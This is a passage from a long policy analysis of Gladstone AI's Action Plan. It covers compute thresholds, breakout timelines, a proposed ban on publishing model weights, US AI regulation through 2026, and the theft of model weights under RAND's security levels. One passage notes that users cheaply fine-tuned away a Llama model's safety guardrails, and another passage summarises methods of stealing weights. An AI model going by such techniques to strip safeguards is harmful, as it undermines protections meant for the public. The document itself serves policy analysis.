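Edouard Harris replied under the review that the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He wrote that they showed how a regulator could work out consistent thresholds, and that any fixed number would soon have been out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but predicted that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. Harris was right about the text, since even the executive summary leaves the choice of thresholds to regulators. But critics had no other numbers to judge, and the authors worked out the examples from their principles, so the numbers show roughly how strict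 they thought a sensible rule might be.

Under the plan, developers would also owe the public a duty of care, which includes preventing accidental harm, stopping their systems from breaking into other people's computers and guarding the weights. Mowshowitz reads this as strict liability, meaning that a developer pays for the harm its model does even if it took reasonable care. A developer could gain protection from this liability by choosing to enter Tier 3, where supervision is tighter. Mowshowitz thinks this option could replace very low thresholds, because each company would judge the danger of its own model and pay if it judged wrongly.

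The worst violations would be crimes. Mowshowitz agreed that ignoring a direct order to stop should be a felony, but thought the offence of breaching "the conditions" of a licence needed a tighter definition. In an emergency the government could suspend licences, make companies switch off particular abilities and, at the extreme, stop AI development across the industry. Companies could sue for their losses if an emergency order later proved unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked the phrase "emergency powers" but wanted the government to have this power.

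Another proposal would restrict publication of research that makes AI more capable. Much of this work happens outside the big labs. One example in the report is FlashAttention, a method that runs language models faster on the same chips by moving less data in and out of memory. Mowshowitz understood the motive but thought the proposal went too far. It would also have stopped academics from publishing ordinary computer science.

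### How a breakout timeline works

Limiting compute is meant to gain time, which Harris and colleagues measure with the breakout timeline. In nuclear non-proliferation, "breakout" is how quickly a country could make enough material for a bomb. For AI, it is how long someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. Their example regime aims to make matching GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions. With that much warning, a government could carry out its contingency plans before the rival model existed. If the planners needed longer, regulators would tighten the limits.

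The following calculation is a simplified illustration, with inputs from other sources rather than from the plan:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Mowshowitz puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, an estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus based on work by the research group Epoch. A commenter on his review gives the rated speed of the H100, the leading AI chip of the time, as 989 trillion operations per second. Meta's engineers reported 38 to 43 per cent utilisation of these chips in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 40 per cent, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

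Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so one chip does roughly 1.9 × 10²² operations in that time. Matching GPT-4's compute in 18 months would take about 1,100 chips, and anybody with more could do it faster. The same commenter put Meta's supply at 350,000 H100s, enough to do the whole calculation in less than two days. The government could therefore guarantee 18 months' warning only if it knew about almost every large group of chips and supervised how their owners used them, so the licences would be of little use without controls on hardware.

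Better algorithms shorten the timeline even without more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same result would need only 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year later, and the 1,100 chips would finish in three months. After another year, they would need about two weeks. To restore the 18 months after the first year, the government would have to cut the allowance to about 185 chips.

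The legal thresholds become less effective in the same way. In the plan's example, a model as good as GPT-4 starts in the forbidden tier. If the computation needed to train it fell sixfold each year, a developer could train an equally good model in Tier 3 after one year and in Tier 2 after two. After three years, the training run would need just under 10²³ operations and fall outside the scheme. The actual rate may differ, but any steady improvement eventually has this effect.

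Regulators could respond by lowering the thresholds. One commenter on Mowshowitz's review thought this very unlikely, and so believed that a lasting limit would have to start much stricter than current models seemed to justify, perhaps strict enough to exclude GPT-4. Another said that a legal cap on compute would encourage researchers to do more with less compute, speeding up the efficiency gains that undermine the cap.

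The authors acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Time, that it could eventually become "impractical to mitigate advanced AI proliferation through compute concentrations at all". They suggested that the agency explore blocking research on algorithmic efficiency, but conceded that this might harm the American AI industry and prove unworkable. The possibility that compute limits will stop working is a more serious weakness than the strictness of the example thresholds, which Congress could have corrected by choosing different numbers.

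### What Rogan's listeners heard

On the podcast, the brothers recommended licensing, legal liability and a new regulatory agency, although they said such agencies "suck". They did not tell listeners that their plan would also outlaw the largest training runs.

The omission may not have been deliberate, since a two-hour conversation leaves out most of a 247-page document. But the ban was prominent enough that Time described it before the other recommendations in its article two months earlier, and the brothers had acknowledged to the magazine that many in the industry would find their proposals overzealous. Somebody who heard only the interview could reasonably have thought the brothers wanted AI companies to get the equivalent of a driving licence, without knowing that the government might forbid any company to build the next generation of models until officials were satisfied with the safety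 of the current one.

### Chip controls

According to Time, the action plan said that controlling the spread of AI hardware might matter more than anything else for long-term safety. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a government cannot easily get them back once they have been exported. The plan's most novel suggestion was to allow some exports only if the chips contained technology that could show whether someone was using them in a large training run. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that such technology offered new ways to check whether countries were keeping to a treaty. The plan also warned that overly strict controls would give foreign buyers who could not get American chips a reason to pay for the development of others.

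The brothers told Rogan that American export controls came in part from their investigation. That cannot be true of the first major controls, which the Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022, before the State Department had advertised the Gladstone study. Those controls restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

The statement could still be partly true. The brothers had briefed officials since 2021, and some of those officials may have had a say in the 2022 rules. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed slightly slower chips that it could legally sell to China. The Gladstone project was well under way by then, so Gladstone might have influenced that revision. But the Commerce Department wrote both sets of rules and justified them mainly by China's use of advanced computing for weapons and military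 planning. The first controls would very likely have looked the same without Gladstone.

In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have regulated access to advanced chips around the world. It caused a backlash among allies, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. President Trump rescinded it, and his own AI strategy of July 2025 promoted sales of American AI technology abroad. The strategy also called for "exploration" of location verification, which is close to an idea of Gladstone's and involves building chips that can report where they are, so that officials can detect smuggling. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank that had championed location verification, welcomed this. It is much less ambitious than what Gladstone's Action Plan proposed, because it could show that a chip had left the country where its buyer said it would stay,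 but not whether anybody was training a forbidden model on it.

### Objections and replies

Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training ban. American policy at the time used compute thresholds to decide which companies had to report on their work, and did not make any training run illegal. Allen expected no change "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz replied that Allen would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold a year or two earlier, and that more shocks were coming.

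Other critics objected that the ban would slow American companies and help their foreign rivals. Gladstone had anticipated this objection. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it answered that its rules would hardly affect most American AI work. Where the rules did slow a lab down, Gladstone accepted the delay, because it thought part of the lab's speed came from imposing risks on everyone else. It also argued that compulsory security would help American companies, which gain little from an invention if a competitor can steal it.

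The security argument is the strongest part of this answer. A lab pays for its own guards and encryption, but the whole country bears some of the loss if its model is stolen, so labs will probably spend too little on security. The claim that the rules would hardly touch most American AI work depends entirely on the threshold. At the plan's example thresholds, Mowshowitz expected severe harm to American competitiveness, with development moving abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China. At his own higher thresholds, he expected almost no harm, except for future models that might be dangerous. One of his readers added that Nvidia stood to earn more than $100 billion a year from its next chips and would probably lobby against any limit on their use.

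VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* reports that Gladstone AI acknowledges regulation could hold back innovation, particularly at small companies. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that they had based their framework on long-term trends and left the details open so that regulators could fit them to the state of AI at the time. He complained that the debate had split between large companies lobbying for light rules and people who wanted "an unrealistic full stop on AI progress". He also told GZERO that the question was not how to stop AI development.

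These descriptions are fair to most of the plan, which leaves ordinary AI work alone, but less fair to the ban. The example threshold would have capped the size of American models at roughly the March 2024 level until the agency raised it. Gladstone meant this as a pause, but a company can't show that a model is safe if the law forbids building it. The agency would have had to infer the model's safety from smaller ones, and Gladstone itself warned that tests on current systems cannot predict which new abilities will appear.

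David Bader, the data scientist who liked several of the plan's ideas, also opposed an outright halt. He told Krietzberg that if people had treated earlier inventions that way, they would have no cars or electric light. He thought rules for AI would be among the hardest any government had tried to write, especially if they had to work internationally.

### What Washington did instead

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy organisation in Washington, proposed much the same thing in a model bill. The bill would have created an agency, also called FAISA, and set out four tiers of concern, but Congress did not pass it. Mowshowitz went through the bill on his blog, TheZvi, in *RTFB* (short for "read the bill").

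California came closer to passing a strict law. Its legislature approved a bill in August 2024 that would have required safety precautions for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

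The federal government dropped even its reporting rules for large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The White House had praised the order in its response to the Action Plan. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

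In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, which set up a voluntary programme in which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. He had declined to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that the order still created a government benchmark for deciding when a model had become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

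Within days of the disclaimer, on 12 June, the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market, according to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of customers that officials had vetted. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, which was also the main economic objection to the Action Plan.

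Organisations that seldom agree described the new arrangement in almost the same terms. The conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) considers it "voluntary" in name only. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also calls it a de facto licensing system, and reports that the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic and let the models return on 1 July.

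The government now does in practice some of what the Action Plan recommended. The plan's agency would have written rules and applied them before training began, whereas the current system applies at release, and companies do not know what standard they have to meet. According to the Center for American Progress, officials had reportedly finished the framework by August but declined to publish it. That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that wants AI regulation, wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes this as typical of Trump's government, which prefers broad executive discretion to ordinary rule-making.

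Discretion also makes it hard to tell whether officials acted for safety or political reasons. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime. The critic suspected that officials acted more from anger at Anthropic, which had tried to limit military use of its AI, than from fear of its model. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the criteria for the decision. Under the Action Plan, a company that thought an emergency order was unjustified could at least have sued for its losses.

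Allen's prediction about the ban has held. In June, fears about what Anthropic's model could do led the government to intervene. That may have been the kind of shock he described, but officials still set no limit on training. States have been more active than Congress. By August 2026, three had passed laws requiring frontier labs to have safety frameworks, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

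Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Action Plan puts the burden on the company, which must get permission before it trains a model. Safety campaigners thought Anthropic's bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

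The compute thresholds that the plan relied on have since become a poorer guide to which models are powerful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were more capable than any before them. Biden's reporting rule and the licence threshold that Mowshowitz thought most practical would both have missed those models. California's 2025 frontier AI law also starts at 10²⁶ operations.

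The plan's example ban, at 10²⁵, might have covered some of them, but it would also have outlawed GPT-4. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A government that controlled the supply of chips could still slow the labs down, even if it could no longer tell which models to worry about from the size of their training runs.

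## The proposal to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models

Harris and colleagues also recommended that authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, for example under open-source licences, with jail as a possible penalty, Time reported. A compute limit would not stop a company that had already trained a model from putting its weights online for anyone to copy.

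The proposal is a little softer than it sounded in the press, since the report recommended that officials consider a ban and did not insist on prison. It is also easy to miss, because the executive summary warns that open-access models make AI especially likely to spread but does not mention a ban.

In the full document, the ban is part of the tier system. Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report*, reads it as letting developers publish the weights of Tier 1 models but not Tier 3 models, and finds it unclear where in Tier 2 the line would fall. The authors describe a leak of Tier 3 weights as "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk".

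Under the plan's example thresholds, the three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 language model would have fallen into three different tiers. Meta, which owns Facebook and was then the main American publisher of open-weight models, released two sizes in April 2024 and a third, much larger one in July. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of one) in the training text, and Meta used about 15 trillion tokens.

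| Llama 3 model | Training compute | Tier | Consequence for Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 7 × 10²³ operations | 2 | Unclear whether it could publish the weights |
| 70 billion weights | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3 | Could train the model under strict controls but not publish it |
| 405 billion weights | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 | Could not train the model at all |

The smallest model only just stays in Tier 2. Meta reported that it scored 68.4 per cent on MMLU, an exam on which 70 per cent would move a model up to Tier 3. Edouard Harris said that all these thresholds were only examples, but similar ones would have ended Meta's policy of publishing its best models.

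### Why the authors wanted a ban

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The company can refuse a request, watch for suspicious customers, correct a fault or withdraw the model. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights, because every downloaded copy works without the company's help.

Edouard Harris told Time that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and that if the model proves dangerous, "all you can do is just take the damage". A model that looks safe at release may also become dangerous later, because programmers keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, for instance by connecting them to other software. Mowshowitz agreed that a model being safe behind a company's defences is weak evidence that it would be safe with its weights published. He thought it more reassuring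 if a clearly stronger model was already open.

The authors were also swayed by how easily and cheaply users can remove a model's safety guardrails once they have the weights. In 2023 researchers did this to a model from Meta's previous Llama generation for less than $200. A developer that trains a model to refuse to help with a weapon cannot stop people who download the model from undoing that training.

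Open weights also help countries that are short of chips, because they can download a finished model and run it with far fewer chips than they would need to train it. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the largest Llama 3 needs roughly 10¹⁵ operations to write a thousand-word answer. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, enough for some 35 billion such answers. With open weights, the breakout timeline, which the example regime aims to keep at 18 months, shrinks to the time needed to download the model.

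The authors also argue that the law has a gap, because nobody can hold an open model's developer liable if a criminal uses the model to do harm. Mowshowitz thought this would become a problem once models were so capable that it was irresponsible to let malicious people have them. In March 2024 he believed they were not yet that capable. But he accepted the authors' view that controls on how people share or use open models do not work. He argued that if dangerous models were freely available, a government trying to contain them would have to supervise every device that could run one, which would be far more intrusive than regulating a few companies.

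### Llama 3 on the podcast

The brothers told Rogan that Llama 3 was close to GPT-4 and that open models trailed the best closed ones by 12 to 18 months. They said Chinese start-ups were building on models that American companies had released. They talked about limiting what people could download but did not mention prison, so listeners heard a milder proposal than the one in the plan.

Their estimate of the lag was good. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 13 months before the first Llama 3 models and 16 months before the largest, which came closest to matching it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, which put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark.

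The brothers were also right about the start-ups, with a qualification. In November 2023 outside developers noticed that 01.AI, a company in Beijing, had used the structure of Meta's Llama for its own model. 01.AI said it had trained the weights itself from scratch. A ban on publishing weights would not have stopped the company from copying the design, which Meta had described in a research paper.

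### The case for open models

The Harrises expected this recommendation to be unpopular. Edouard told Time that open source was "generally a wonderful phenomenon" and that they had "spent a lot of time looking for ways around suggesting measures like this". To judge whether a ban was the only option, a reader would need to know which alternatives they rejected and why.

Greg Allen, the policy expert who thought a training ban so unlikely, had some sympathy with the worry about open models, but he objected that American law would not apply abroad. "Would that just mean that the open source community would move to Europe?" he asked. Europe was a realistic destination, because the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved two days after the plan came out, is less strict. It places extra duties on developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the same threshold as the plan's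 example ban, but they may still train such models and publish the weights if they assess and reduce the risks.

Advocates of open models argue that science depends on them. Researchers outside the big companies can examine and alter an open model directly, but with a closed one they mostly just see its answers. According to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, considered open source important to making AI safer. Gladstone's plan also depends partly on open models, because Gladstone expected researchers to use them in some of the safety work it wanted the government to fund.

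In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered the same question. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* accepted that restrictions could make biological weapons harder to develop and keep "countries of concern" from building on American models, but it did not recommend a ban. NTIA found that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, and said it should first collect evidence, then evaluate it and act on the results. Gladstone had already pointed out a weakness in this cautious approach, which is that nobody can recall a published model if the evidence comes from a disaster.

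Defenders of open models argue that they help competition, because start-ups can adapt them without paying a developer for access or depending on its goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. Closed labs stand to gain from such rules, but Nvidia, which organised an industry letter defending open models that July, also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips that people need to run them.

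Advocates also fear that a few companies and governments will decide who may use AI. An example came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anyone with a downloaded model could have kept using it. Gladstone sees that independence as the danger, because the same shutdown would not stop a terrorist who had a copy.

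### How the lead passed to China

Mowshowitz wrote in March 2024 that China had done little impressive work in AI beyond copying or stealing from Americans, including copying freely available open models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning system of the time. Meta said in early 2024 that it intended to build AGI and make it open source, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

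President Trump's AI strategy of the same month is also called an AI Action Plan, but its advice on open models was the opposite of Gladstone's. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* reproduces the passage, in which the administration praises models that start-ups can use "without being dependent on a closed model provider" and tells the government to encourage such models. The administration hoped that businesses and researchers around the world would build on American models. Gladstone had treated publication as helping America's rivals, while the White House saw a risk that the rest of the world would standardise on Chinese models if American companies kept theirs closed.

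By July 2026 China dominated the field, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The Chinese start-up Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American companies were now among those with the most to lose from restrictions on Chinese models. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey, who represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, as saying a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models from China and elsewhere.

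Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between a closed model reaching some level on a benchmark and the first open model matching it. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind on average. In January 2026, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two figures cover different sets of models, and both predate Kimi K3, so neither is a precise guide to the present gap. Both are well below the 12 to 18 months the brothers gave Rogan. They may somewhat understate the lag, because closed labs have stronger systems they have not released, and some models do better on benchmarks than in practical work.

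American and European companies still publish weights. Mistral, based in Paris, has done so since 2023. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, which were less capable than the best models it sold access to. They were its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

Capabilities still flow from America to China, but by a different route. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. If the accusation is right, the Chinese open models owe part of their quality to closed American ones. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented this, since distillation requires only the model's answers.

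### What an American ban could still do

The success of Kimi K3 revived talk of a ban in Washington. Some officials in July 2026 were reportedly considering whether to forbid American companies to use Chinese weights, whereas Gladstone had wanted to stop developers from publishing weights. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that 77 organisations signed Nvidia's letter against restrictions. The three leading American labs were not among the first signers. According to Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, OpenAI and Google joined after people began to remark on their absence, and Anthropic never did. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open models only days earlier, so it may have signed more for public relations than because of its view of the risk.

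Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him as saying that forbidding American firms to use Chinese models would not improve safety "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The administration did not impose a general ban. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reports that by mid-October it had not put any Chinese lab on its trade blacklist over distillation either, and describes a narrower approach that includes keeping Chinese models out of government purchases.

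Gladstone's version of the ban would do very little to stop the misuse of a model like gpt-oss, because anyone who wants an open model for a cyberattack can already download a stronger Chinese one. It would matter more if an American lab decided to publish a model well ahead of any from China. The ban would then keep that level of ability from becoming widely available until a Chinese lab caught up, probably for some months. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already keep their best models closed because they earn money by selling access, so for now the law would mostly forbid something they don't want to do. It would still protect against a change of strategy, such as the one Meta once announced.

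The value of those months depends on the danger. Software companies can find and repair many security holes in that time. The delay may help less against biological threats. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defending against a pandemic would take years even in the best case. A narrow rule on specialised biological models, which the NTIA discussed, might therefore do more good than a general ban. It would also cost start-ups less, since few of them need such models.

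Several proposals would replace the ban with a test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, in which developers may publish more capable models if they can show the risks are acceptable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds safeguards that are harder to remove and better defences in society. Amodei wants compulsory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick's headline on Anthropic's position was "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". His suspicion is understandable, because a test can become a ban in practice if it requires safeguards to withstand a determined user, which might exclude every powerful open model.

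Neither a ban nor a test in American law would bind Moonshot when it publishes in China. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if the government applies them at the right points in the supply chain, before anyone publishes the weights. For a Chinese lab, the obvious point is the supply of advanced chips, which Gladstone also wanted to control.

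## The claim that China is stealing models from American labs

Export controls on chips can slow a Chinese lab that trains its own models, but they matter much less if the lab can steal a finished one. The brothers told Rogan that a hostile state had tried at least once to steal the weights of a leading model. In June 2024, a few weeks after the interview, Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that what Americans were developing was "just being stolen on a routine basis".

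An attempted theft can fail, and Harris's phrase could cover anything from a set of weights to a chip design. Nothing made public shows that China routinely steals the weights of American models. There is good evidence that people have stolen other secrets from American AI companies, and American security agencies say Chinese companies have copied models on a huge scale by asking them questions and collecting the answers.

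### What the brothers had seen and what they had heard

As outside consultants, the brothers were unlikely to see a theft themselves. They could report firsthand what lab employees told them and how those employees talked about security. Their claims about theft were hearsay, although some of their sources may have been in a good position to know.

The alleged attempt to steal a leading model is the most serious spying claim the brothers made to Rogan. It is plausible, since intelligence agencies try to break into most organisations that hold valuable technology. The brothers also said that staff at one lab had a running joke that they were a rival country's top AI lab. The joke shows that some employees expected spies to get their work, but it is poor evidence that spies had done so, because people also joke about dangers they have only read about.

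The founders also claimed that China is very good at absorbing what it steals. That judgement of Chinese engineering has held up well. Since 2025, Chinese labs have shown that they can build and run models close to the best American ones, though this ability also gives China less need to steal.

As an example of poor security, Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times about staff taking their laptops "down the street to the nearest Starbucks" and working there. It is unclear from the article whether he had seen this himself. Gladstone had also heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Edouard Harris thought security was "far lower" at smaller labs than at large companies such as Google and Microsoft.

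In one story from the article, a security official at one lab reportedly told an AI worker that the lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling its own had appeared in China. An insider described the conversation to Gladstone, and Edouard Harris described it to the newspaper. If the official reasoned this way, the brothers were right to be dismayed, because a government that had stolen a model might use it quietly for hacking or intelligence work and would have good reason to keep it off public leaderboards.

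The official's reasoning is weak, but that does not prove the brothers' claim. If theft is possible even when no copy appears in China, and people also treat a good Chinese model as a sign of theft, then nothing that happens in China can count against the accusation. Evidence of routine theft has to come from the American side, such as intrusions, stolen files or prosecutions. The article contains no example of a stolen model.

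Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it takes security seriously and that safety "has always been a core element of our work". It did not address the specific accusations, which were not about any named lab. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. In 2023 Google DeepMind had told members of the House of Representatives that it was rethinking how it published its research, because it worried about how China would use the work. Chinese engineers could also learn a great deal from American labs just by reading their papers.

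### Why a thief would want the weights

At the end of May 2024, the month of the interview, the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which has become the standard reference on the subject. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They reported the size of each group and where the experts disagreed, which Gladstone had not done for its two hundred interviewees.

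RAND focuses on the weights because a thief who has them doesn't need the computing power, training data and engineering know-how required to reproduce the model. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model and has to know its basic design, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

Stealing a model avoids the large cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million saved by stealing GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief would also avoid the developer's safeguards, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

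Trade secrets are less useful to a rival than weights, because the rival still has to train its own model, but they are much easier to carry away. The weights for a model like GPT-4 take up terabytes, while a description of its design might fit on one page or in an engineer's memory. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier study's method to this kind of know-how and identifies 44 ways to steal it, some of which can require only a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Unless it has weights stored on it, the laptop in the café is therefore a more obvious danger to trade secrets than to weights.

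Model weights are large, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Suppose a server writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers, which is about 40 kilobytes of text. If its hardware lets nothing out faster than that, copying one terabyte would take about 290 days. An attacker who controls a hundred such servers would need only about three days, so defenders also have to watch for traffic that does not look like answers to customers. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would do little good and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

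### The five security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are familiar, such as tricking an employee into giving away a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, extortion, having an agent apply for a job at the lab and, at the extreme, military takeover. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker complete remote control of a device. Because a thief needs only one method that works, strong protection against one does not make up for weakness against another.

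The study therefore grades security by the most capable attacker a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, fairly regular software updates, basic training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, strict rules for remote work, outside security reviews |
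| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, a programme to detect insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits in the hardware on how fast data can leave, special hardware for every outside connection, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight layers |

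By this scale, the practices the brothers described would fail at a low level. A lab that lets staff keep weights on their laptops does not meet SL2, which is meant to stop ordinary professional criminals. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI after RAND's study came out, said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own machines, but expected labs to confine the weights to data centres.

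Protecting a model from China's intelligence services would require SL4 or SL5 security, depending on how badly they wanted it. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national-security community. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Unlike a nuclear-weapons laboratory, an AI company also has to connect its most valuable secret to the internet to sell access to it.

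The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about what it takes to stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the best attackers. They also disagreed about whether a model could be secure if more than a few dozen employees had access to its weights, and some thought a limit that low was unworkable. Gladstone's general complaint about weak security was well within expert opinion, but there was no agreed standard by which a lab could judge whether it had done enough to keep China out.

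### How competition affects spending on security

The brothers blamed poor security on the race between the labs. Even a chief executive who worries about spies will hesitate to pay for protection if rivals do not.

A made-up example shows how this could leave the country worse off. Suppose that $100 million a year of extra security would cut a lab's annual risk of theft from 20 to 5 per cent. If the lab expects a theft to cost it $400 million, the extra security would save it an average of $60 million a year, so the lab would lose money by buying it. If the theft would also cost the rest of the country $1.6 billion, the security would prevent an average total loss of $300 million a year, so the country as a whole would gain from it.

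The usual remedy for this kind of problem is to subsidise the spending or make it compulsory, and the brothers wanted both. The government would help the labs defend themselves, and the law would set a minimum that every lab had to meet. A legal minimum removes the fear of falling behind an American competitor, since the competitor has to meet it too. Government help makes sense because intelligence agencies know more than any company about how foreign spies work. But it wouldn't guarantee security, since RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies.

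American law does not slow down Chinese labs, and people in the industry had told the brothers that they did not want to lose time on safety and security "because then the Chinese will catch up". Edouard Harris called this an illusion. He thought America had no lead to protect, because China was taking whatever American labs developed.

His answer works only if the thefts are real and include the most important secrets. If China can steal each new model within a month, America's lead is one month however fast its labs work. If China has to build an equivalent model itself, which has taken it an average of seven months since 2023, a lab that spent six weeks on better security would still come out well ahead. But if China is not stealing the models, those six weeks shorten the lead by the same amount. The brothers' economic argument is sound however often theft happens, but their reply to people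 who worry about losing the race depends on how often it does.

The theory also leaves out that companies have a strong commercial reason to guard weights, because they make money by selling access to models nobody else has. This reason has grown stronger as the models have become more expensive. It might be enough to make companies protect their weights from criminals and competitors, but it probably would not persuade them to adopt SL4 or SL5, which RAND expected to require large sacrifices of convenience and productivity.

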